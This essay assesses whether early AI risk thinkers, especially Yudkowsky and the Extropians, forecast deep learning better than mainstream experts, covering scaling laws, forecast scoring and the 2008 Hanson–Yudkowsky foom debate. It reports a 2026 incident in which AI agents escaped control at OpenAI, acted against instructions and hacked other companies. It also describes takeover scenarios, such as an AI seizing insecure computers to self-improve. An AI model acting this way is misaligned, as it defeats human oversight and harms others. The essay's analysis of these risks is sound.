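# Did AI risk thinkers forecast deep learning better than mainstream experts?

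## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

The AI risk community is a loose network of writers, researchers and funders who, before about 2020, took seriously the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence would cause a catastrophe. It grew up around the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Many members also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. They worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, and what it might do if its aims differed from its makers' aims.

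In the 2020s AI improved much faster than most people had expected. Members of the AI risk community and their sympathisers began to argue that people should take the community's warnings of catastrophe seriously, because it had seen this progress coming and mainstream experts (AI researchers in general, whatever their view of the risk) had not.

Dylan Matthews was once a skeptic. As a journalist at Vox, he went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and left worried that a movement which could help the world's poorest people was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" and that he now trusts "this specific community of people" much more than he did. His evidence is mostly the careers of three people he met at the conference: Chris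 Olah, who went on to cofound the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. They bet their careers on AI and succeeded. Matthews also praises the forecasts for 2025 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who come from the same milieu. He discloses that he now works for a foundation that funds this field.

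Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made the argument more briefly in 2023, saying that few people predicted such fast progress, but many of those who did also predicted existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. Bregman (2026) makes the boldest version of the claim in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, which asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that sounds reasonable and keeps getting the future wrong, and another that sounds insane and has been "right again and again, for over a decade".

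Ngo's statement concerns how many of the people who got the pace right were worried. It is easy to misread as a claim about how many worried people got the pace right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community had 200 members, all worried, and the rest of the field had 10,000. If twenty people foresaw the pace and twelve of them were from the worried community, then 6% of the worried people were right, against 0.08% of everyone else. For anyone deciding whom to trust, it would matter both that the worried people were 75 times as likely to be right and that 188 of the 200 were still wrong.

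### Three claims that need different evidence

Matthews, Ngo and Bregman are not all defending the same thing. Their statements run together three claims:

1. Early attention: the AI risk community took transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) seriously before others did.
2. Foresight about the path: the community predicted how AI would improve, and how fast.
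3. Scored accuracy: the community's forecasts beat those of mainstream experts when someone marks both against the outcomes.

Early attention is the easiest claim to establish. Dated essays, grants and career choices are enough, together with evidence that mainstream experts were ignoring or dismissing the subject at the time. Most of Matthews's evidence is of this kind. He writes that the people he met were united by "an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important", but that they disagreed, then and now, about the dangers. Someone open to that idea might give it a probability of 5% or of 90%. Openness also does little to separate people with insight from people who are drawn to enormous possibilities in general. To tell them apart, one has to know what else they took seriously and how it turned out. Matthews acknowledges this problem when he mentions the Extropians, a circle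 of technological optimists that began in the late 1980s, as a case of the same kind of speculation going badly wrong. The engineer Dan Luu reports a similar result on a larger scale. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he recalls that in 2022 he checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong.

Foresight about the path is harder to show. The evidence has to be a text that was written before the results came in and that names a method or a rate of progress. Someone who expected a small team to write the code for a general intelligence by 2010 was paying attention early but was wrong about the path. One informal review suggests that this combination was common. For *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026), Claude assessed several documents from before 2015. It judged that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*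 and a 2006 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Singularity Institute, were both mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. The person who commissioned the assessments had not vetted them, so they are little more than a lead to follow up.

Bregman's claim is about scored accuracy, which needs the strictest evidence. Both groups must give numerical answers to the same questions at about the same time, and every answer must count, including those that proved badly wrong. Whoever does the scoring must also decide who belongs to which group before looking at the results. This is hard because some of the best early forecasters of scaling, such as the DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, were leading AI researchers who also worried about AI.

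Bregman's comparison does not meet this standard. The experts he presents as unreliable are people who call AI a con or a bubble, above all the technology writer Ed Zitron, who by Luu's count got 25 of 26 predictions wrong. But Zitron is a critic of the industry, and forecasting better than him does not show how the community compares with the thousands of people who were publishing AI research.

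### What there was to predict

Nearly all of this progress came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how wrong its output is (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, unlike those of the hand-designed programs that many people once expected to lead to AGI.

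A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how low a probability it gave the actual next token, on average. A loss of 2, in the usual units, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13%.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, approximate it as six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The approximation puts its training compute at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

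A scaling law is a measured regularity by which the loss falls predictably as compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and found that, when compute was the limiting factor and the other ingredients were well chosen, the loss L followed

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where C is compute and C_c is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would come down to about 2.67. To halve the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. These are poor returns, but they were steady ones, and the trend held over some eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute.

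The formula cannot hold forever, because text is never perfectly predictable. Textbook versions, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the regularity first, wrongly recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models and only a little on more data. Two years later a group at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted that group's data and corrected several of its numbers, but confirmed the equal split.

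A fall in a model's loss is also different from a gain in its skills. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes as the loss falls, and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Saying that somebody "foresaw scaling" can therefore mean at least three things: that they expected the loss to keep falling, that they expected the lower loss to bring useful abilities, or that they accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging simple networks is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. The evidence for the first is now very strong, but the scaling hypothesis is still in dispute.

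The date of a forecast matters as much as its content, since every success made the next one easier to predict. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network of 60 million parameters sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses only 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier method. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as the 2012 image network. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought this progress to the general public's attention. A person who bet on large neural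 networks in 2010 took a much greater risk than someone who made the same bet in 2021, when OpenAI had already published a graph of the trend.

People now judge all these forecasts against the AI of December 2026, though forecasts about AGI itself are still unresolved. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The company has since published solutions to hundreds of other open problems. By April, AI agents could finish, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three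 hours. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August, up from about 1% a few months earlier. Bregman reports that the research group METR examined Anthropic's work and concluded that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the speedup coming from AI. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Yet Todd sees no large effect so far on economic output or employment, and people still do most of the world's mental work.

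### How to score a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. People usually quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. A forecaster whose median is 2050 puts half of the probability before that year and half after it, and may well put 15% on the years before 2030. If AGI came in 2029, that forecaster would look badly wrong to anyone who saw only the median, but would have been much less wrong than someone who had put 1% on those years. Judging which of the two had better judgement would take many forecasts, because a single event can't settle it.

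The usual tool for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten events, seven of which happen, scores 0.01 on each hit and 0.81 on each miss, for an average of 0.25. Giving every event 50% would produce the same average, and giving every event 70% would produce a better one, 0.21. A list of correct predictions, however long, therefore cannot establish scored accuracy, because it leaves out the misses and usually the probabilities too.

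Much of what people want to know about AI progress is a quantity, such as a benchmark score, and the natural way to judge a forecast of a quantity is by how far it was from the result. Some suitable comparisons exist. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the answers to one survey after a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a longer span, with 38 resolved questions that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) had answered. Neither covers the 1990s or 2000s, when the community's founders made their most distinctive predictions. The only evidence from those years is texts, and readers have to judge how much a vague sentence committed its author to.

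### From progress to danger

Even if the community did predict AI progress better than anyone else, it would not follow that its members are right about catastrophe. In 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini dismissed worries about GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3. He later decided, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, that he had been "right for the wrong reasons", since GPT-2 was harmless only because it was incompetent. He then set out the argument that should have persuaded him at the time. Its first step is the claim that language models will become much more capable, and the case for serious harm still has to be made after that.

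Another example with invented numbers shows how much step one can raise the overall risk. Suppose that in 2015 a person gave a 20% chance to AGI within twenty years and a 10% chance to catastrophe if AGI arrived, for an overall risk of 2%. If progress since then has raised the first figure to 90%, the overall risk is now 9%. That increase is large and vindicates those who wanted the subject taken seriously, but it comes entirely from the first figure. The people who now say that catastrophe is nearly certain differ from everyone else mainly over the second figure, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and benchmark scores have little bearing on it.

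A good record might still count indirectly, as a sign of good judgement. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel applied the same reasoning to a bad record. He listed several dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky that had failed or seemed likely to fail, and concluded that readers should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom no more weight than the view of any other smart person who had long studied the matter. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the bad examples and that a full survey would look better. His inference and Matthews's both depend on the assumption that skill in one kind of forecast carries over to the other.

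Whether it does depends on how people reached their predictions. Extrapolating a curve of compute was a good way to forecast capability, but it can't show what a capable system will try to do. Abstract reasoning about the goals of intelligent machines produced a theory of danger that gave no indication that something like GPT-3 was coming. Credit for forecasting capability therefore doesn't automatically extend to claims about danger, or the reverse. A general willingness to follow an argument to a strange conclusion could carry over, and this seems to be the trait Matthews admires, but it has also led to many wrong conclusions.

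There is now some evidence about the danger itself. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* notes that the agents acted against their instructions, and says this closely resembles what people in the community had been predicting since the 2000s. The resemblance is real, and it supports their warnings more directly than any score on a mathematics test. The incident is evidence that AI agents will sometimes escape control, but it falls well short of evidence that they will cause a catastrophe.

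## The Singularity Institute's early predictions

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000 with the aim of building a superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky was about twenty, and he then feared a catastrophe from nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 1999 essay in which he argued that such machines were close, because laboratories could already turn any DNA sequence into the corresponding protein and use atomic force probes to position single atoms. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous, suggested they would arrive in 2013. Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that someone would then misuse the technology, perhaps destroying the planet, and he thought the only way to prevent this was to create a superintelligence first.

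Nobody has built such machines yet, so the nanotechnology forecast failed. His first dates for AI are harder to judge. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed 2010 as the target for the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would prefer 2005. But he described 2010 as a deadline for reaching the Singularity before nanotechnology arrived, not as the most likely date. It would be unfair to say, on this text alone, that he predicted superhuman AI by 2010.

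By 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". A reader of the Extropians' mailing list asked why his expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that January that even 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", which is a cluster of ordinary computers.

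He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons perform only about 200 steps a second, and he reasoned that the brain needs so many of them mainly to do in parallel what a faster machine could do in sequence. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a cut of that size means they reach the required power 15 to 20 years sooner, about the gap between 2025 and 2008. He added that nanotechnology, cognitive science and commercial AI had all moved faster than he expected. But the first reason he gave was an insight into design that he had not tested by building anything.

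Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to these dates, so they have no Brier score. He later said he got the range of 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely. The range was still too narrow. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, recalled in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that he had said in 1993 he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates. Yudkowsky's range started in the same year but ended ten years earlier. As of December 2026, Vinge's range has not yet ended, and it looks a good deal more plausible than it did in 2010.

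The institute's public statements soon became vaguer. In a self-description quoted in an April 2004 blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), the institute expected smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades" and allowed that it might come from enhancing human brains instead of from AI. The range of dates and methods is so broad that the statement hardly counts as a forecast.

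### A mind written by hand

The dates were wrong partly because the plan behind them was wrong. Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on until it was superhuman. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb and could revise them. Eurisko had done well at tasks as different as playing games and designing computer chips.

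In Yudkowsky's scheme, programmers would assemble the seed AI from "domdules" (domain modules). Each module would let the AI represent things of one kind, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent something that met the goal. To get help with a company's cash flow, a programmer would write a cash flow module and plug it into a shared core, Aicore, which supplied general skills such as planning, prediction and the analysis of causes. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it would soon learn to look for them in cash flow. In the first version, the programmer would write the functions for noticing facts by hand, and each would have a meaning that a person could grasp at once, unlike the parameters of a trained neural network.

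The plan also called for a new programming language, Flare, which would store programs, their data and their running state in one format, XML. XML would let a programmer attach a note to anything. Yudkowsky believed that people think by noting arbitrary facts about things and then acting on the notes, so a language built on annotation would be closer to human thought. Later versions would merge with Aicore until a Flare program was essentially a thought in the AI. At the time of the plan, Flare amounted to half a megabyte of design notes, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", but the 2001 documentation promised that people would solve problems in Flare that they could not realistically solve in any other language.

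All this assumed, as Yudkowsky said directly, that the hard part of making a mind was designing it. He thought a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming, and he did not believe that a handful of simple principles would be enough, however much hardware or knowledge went with them. GPT-3 combined a few fairly simple principles with a lot of hardware and text, so his view comes close to rejecting the scaling hypothesis two decades before it became popular.

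His estimate of computing power was off by a similar margin, at least given how AI actually developed. A respectable Beowulf cluster in 2001 might have had a hundred computers, each doing a billion useful operations a second. It would have needed about 95,000 years to perform the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. A cleverer design might need far fewer operations, but nobody has found one.

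The original plan was right about one important thing, that AI would first make money as a tool for programmers. Yudkowsky argued that source code was AI's natural domain because people have no part of the brain for code as they have for vision, and that businesses would pay well for cheaper software. He expected the profits to support an industry that would produce better AI. Something like this has happened, although the AI learned to program by training on vast quantities of text and code. The original plan has also held up better than a later revision on two points. It called for starting an AI industry, and it said that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. A note that Yudkowsky added after the institute opened said that starting an industry might be unnecessary, since a private team could now design the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought.

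### What he thought of neural networks

Yudkowsky's opinions on neural networks are better documented for 2007 and 2008, when he was writing the essays around which the online forum LessWrong later formed. In one, he makes fun of people outside AI who always suggest neural networks when asked for a revolutionary idea. He observed that they had been doing this for three decades and there was still no general intelligence. Elsewhere he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons", and said that a standard trained network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

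Yudkowsky backed his mockery with an argument that a network can be parallel, interconnected and complicated, like a brain, and still lack whatever makes the brain intelligent. That might come less from neurons than from the long pressure of natural selection. He disliked the hope that intelligence would emerge from a network whose makers did not understand it, but he wrote enthusiastically about a robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons. Its builders had given each neuron its own name and equation and knew exactly how the network worked.

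That hope has done very well since, and LessWrong's users have argued for years about how much this should count against Yudkowsky. His best-informed defender is Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who embraced the scaling hypothesis early. Branwen says that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and mainly objected that they were black boxes and so would be extremely hard to make safe. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, Branwen says, but so did Branwen himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked into the subject. Branwen recalls that in 2008 the field's most enthusiastic promoters had little better to show than wins in handwritten-digit recognition contests.

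The strongest evidence for this reading is a book chapter on AI and global risk that Yudkowsky published in 2008. He lists neural networks among the techniques that had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades", and complains that users cannot tell how a network reaches its decisions. He also describes a nightmare in which the world has a stock of mature, powerful and publicly available AI techniques that people can combine into a dangerous AI but cannot use to build a safe one. Someone who thought networks were a dead end would have had no reason to worry about this. The passage is the best piece of foresight in his early writing, but it is about danger, and he does not predict there that networks would get AI to that point.

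Branwen's critics collected the mocking passages and asked whether they were more likely to have been written by someone who expected neural networks to succeed or by someone who didn't. For example, Yudkowsky wrote of people who build a brain-like network and wait for intelligence to emerge: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" That is hard to read as a remark about timing. One defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about any promise he saw in networks because he feared encouraging dangerous research. The critics replied that he could then have said nothing at all, or published a cryptographic hash of his prediction so that he could prove later what he had predicted. The same defender correctly pointed out that the networks of 2007 were not the ones that eventually worked, which needed better designs and much faster computers. But he conceded that the episode still counts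 against Yudkowsky's judgement about which research would succeed.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, to lead all the way to AGI. He added that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, was already beyond the point he had expected the method to reach. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. Branwen takes this as doubt about one wave of neural network research, which is compatible with believing that some later wave would succeed.

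Yudkowsky may have thought that neural networks could work someday, but he misjudged deep learning, the wave that mattered. He was wrong about the method as well as the timing, because for most of this period he expected a hand-designed mind to arrive first. By 2023, the poor results of 2008 could no longer excuse the mistake. AlphaGo and GPT-3 had already appeared, yet GPT-4 still exceeded what he had thought neural networks could do.

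Branwen is more convincing when he says the error was widespread. Few people in AI expected much from neural networks in 2008, so Yudkowsky was probably no more wrong than a typical researcher. The exceptions were mostly people who worked on neural networks. In a 2007 lecture at Google that hinted at what was coming, Geoffrey Hinton described a network that learned to compress images of handwriting into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct them. This stage needed no labels, so the network could learn from any amount of data. A second, small network could then learn to identify the characters from a modest number of labelled examples.

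### Should the old misses count?

Ben Garfinkel raised this record in the argument about trust in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had written that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity". Garfinkel treats the forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI as clear failures. His other examples are more disputable. One is Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would arrive. Another is the estimate of around a 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalls making in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments for doom still had large gaps. A third is Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments" to explain why advanced AI would be dangerous. These arguments start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity, and Garfinkel agrees with later critics that one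 can infer little from them about how real systems will behave.

Those last two are not failed predictions, because the quality of the arguments for doom is still in dispute, and someone who finds them convincing will not see a mistake. The two clear failures provide most of the evidence. Garfinkel's judgement of the technical work is also tentative. He had only skimmed some of it, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

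Garfinkel raises the obvious excuse that Yudkowsky was young, but answers that Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject and that the belief resembles his current one, since in both cases he sees a very high chance of near-term doom from an emerging technology. Youth is a good enough excuse for 1999 but a weaker one for 2005, when Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties and still looking for programmers to build an AI from his own theory. He wrote then that the project might need only a few people, but that they would have to be brilliant.

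Yudkowsky has also disowned his early work. He once asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Garfinkel reports a similar statement covering everything before 2003. It would be unreasonable to hold him to the details of Flare. But Garfinkel found that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly discussed his slowness to see that a superhuman AI might be dangerous, and said little about why he had expected to build one by 2010.

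Richard Ngo's reply was the most forceful. He thinks Yudkowsky is one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Others, he argues, have cleaner records because they never made any big claims. Ngo thinks readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his worldview a good deal of weight. If Yudkowsky gives 90% to the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%, halving his figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces a combined estimate of about 20%. That is only double everyone else's estimate, and Ngo argues that a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

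Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the differences are often far larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At a 50% chance of doom, the same work loses only half its value. Ngo objected that nobody should adopt a single number from Yudkowsky without also adopting his other beliefs, such as his pessimism about whether money spent on AI safety does any good.

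Garfinkel replied to Ngo that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight are separate questions, which seems right. Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky, based on how early he paid attention to the subject, but a much weaker one for trusting his dates or percentages. Others were early without making the same mistakes. Vinge made an equally grand claim with more modest confidence, and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines would match people in about forty years, which still looks reasonable. Ngo adds that effective altruists moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's position in the decade up to 2022, and considers this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. The shift is evidence that Yudkowsky was persuasive, but not that he was accurate, since most of what he persuaded them of has not been tested.

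### The Extropians

Yudkowsky developed these ideas alongside others on the extropians mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names him among its notable members, along with Bostrom, Drexler and Hanson. Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI research, was also on the list, so the line between this circle and mainstream experts was already blurred in the 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that AI enthusiasts, including Yudkowsky, used the list to argue that self-improving AI could lead to a fast explosion of intelligence.

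In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) went back through the Extropians' archives and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk they had covered by 1996. This is good evidence that they paid attention to the subject early. Tabarrok also reviewed forecasts that seven Extropians, including Drexler, made in 1995 about developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Drexler did worst of the seven. He expected that by about now there would be working atomic assemblers, revival of people frozen after death, and human minds running on computers, none of which exists.

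Drexler's admirers say he is worth reading for what is possible, not for when it will happen. They note that in 1986 he foresaw a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and that if his other predictions came true over the next thirty years, he would have been wrong only by a factor of two. But a factor of two in timing is the difference between a forecast for 2025 and one for 2055, and most of the argument over AI timelines is about dates within that range. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, a veteran of the list, used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistically optimistic, but says that recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid change.

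## The 2008 debate over how AI would arrive

By the end of 2008 Yudkowsky had become much vaguer about when AI would arrive, but he still had a definite idea of how. He thought one AI would improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with him, thought this very unlikely, and the two argued about it in a long series of posts. They called the scenario "foom", meaning a takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable) that is both sudden and local. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later summaries.

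The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a good test of whether the AI risk community's early forecasts were right about how fast AI would advance but wrong about what form it would take. Both men described the path to AI in detail and disagreed about nearly every part of it.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky pictured a small team, much like those already trying to build AGI, making a few deep discoveries about intelligence, combining them with published work, and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. In 2011 he guessed that the field needed about ten more insights, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. He also suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, though he admitted that he had no real numbers to support this.

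He explained what would happen next with some simple mathematics. Suppose that researchers whose own abilities never change add a fixed amount m to an AI's ability each year. After t years its ability is y = mt, a straight line. If the AI does the research itself, and improves at a rate proportional to its ability, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

If an AI's ability grows at a rate proportional to that ability, it grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. But people with unchanging brains had already produced exponential progress in computer chips, so Yudkowsky expected faster-than-exponential growth once computers took over the research. He argued that a process that feeds back on itself like this will either fizzle out or explode, because only a very exact rate of diminishing returns would produce a steady climb.

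An AI could also leap ahead by acquiring hardware. One that had been improving slowly on a thousand processors might take over badly defended computers across the internet. The extra computing power might then allow each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that a few insights would be enough came mostly from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, at least 90% of it probably junk, and its 30,000 or so genes must build the whole body as well as the brain. He inferred that the brain's basic design must be compact. Humans and chimpanzees also have brains with almost the same parts, and their ancestors separated about five million years ago, which left evolution too little time to build much new machinery. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science, so he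 concluded that a small change in design can make an enormous difference to ability. He saw no reason to think that evolution had stopped anywhere near the best possible design.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel calls these very weak justifications for such an extreme forecast. The genome argument has some merit, since the program that trains a language model is also short. But a short program can still need enormous amounts of computation and experience. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, more than 400 times the size of the genome, and training had to set all of them. The comparison with chimpanzees is an even bigger problem for Yudkowsky, because a believer in the scaling hypothesis could use it to argue that enlarging an old design is enough. Yudkowsky himself said that people have "larger versions of some brain areas", and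 the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

### A city full of small improvements

Hanson thought that powerful things usually owe their power to many small causes, and he liked to compare a mind to New York. Someone could plan a city with better roads and subways and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's advantage is the people and businesses it already has. He thought a mind likewise gets most of its power from its "content", meaning the facts, habits and ways of directing attention it has accumulated, and relatively little from its architecture, or basic design.

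Hanson argued that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity had already learned, which no isolated team could supply. He expected many companies to improve AI by copying one another's advances, with much of the progress coming from cheaper hardware. He thought the economy might grow far faster as a result, but that the gains would be widely spread.

Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should succeed where the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had not. In the 1960s Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson also pointed to the rise of farming and of industry, each of which made the world economy grow perhaps a hundred times faster.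 The places that went first gained only a modest lead, because others could copy them.

Hanson also doubted Yudkowsky's mathematics. He argued that anyone can pick two things that speed each other up and show them growing to infinity, but that in a real economy dozens of factors limit one another, and the total usually shows ordinary exponential growth. He estimated that an AI going from insignificance to world domination would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, in about a week.

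Garfinkel attributes a version of this claim to Yudkowsky, which is a little unfair. The number was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right for a week, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and he wrote that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. His theory therefore allows for several years of gradual progress before the critical point. Hanson never ruled foom out, and called it a small chance that somebody ought to be working on.

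### Scoring the two pictures

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review of the debate, compares how much later events would have surprised each man's followers, prediction by prediction, and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Scoring the main features as of December 2026 gives a similar result.

| Feature | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
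| Compute | A desktop might be enough | Cheaper hardware drives progress | Leading models need huge data centres | Hanson |
| Human data | A little to start with | A vast inheritance | Models train on an enormous amount of human writing | Hanson |
| Generality | One design learns many jobs | Many specialised parts | One type of network handles text, images and code | Yudkowsky |
| Leading developers | One small team | Many firms sharing advances | A few large companies, close together | Mostly Hanson |
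| Pace | A sudden leap past a threshold | Gradual gains | Fast gains, with no leap by one AI so far | Hanson so far |
| Economic effects before AGI | Very small | Widespread | A large industry, but little effect on total output | Partly Hanson |
| Source of ability | Programmers' insights, then self-rewriting | Hand-coded knowledge, then learning | Training | Neither |

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about compute. In December 2008 he listed several ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to work out how many operations the brain performs each second, raise enough venture capital for a computer that fast, and run the best available neural networks on it. He allowed that such a belief might be true, but he was mocking it, and the leading AI companies went on to do something close to it. According to the 2023 review, the compute used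 for machine learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. At that rate, it grew about 65,000-fold over the eight years.

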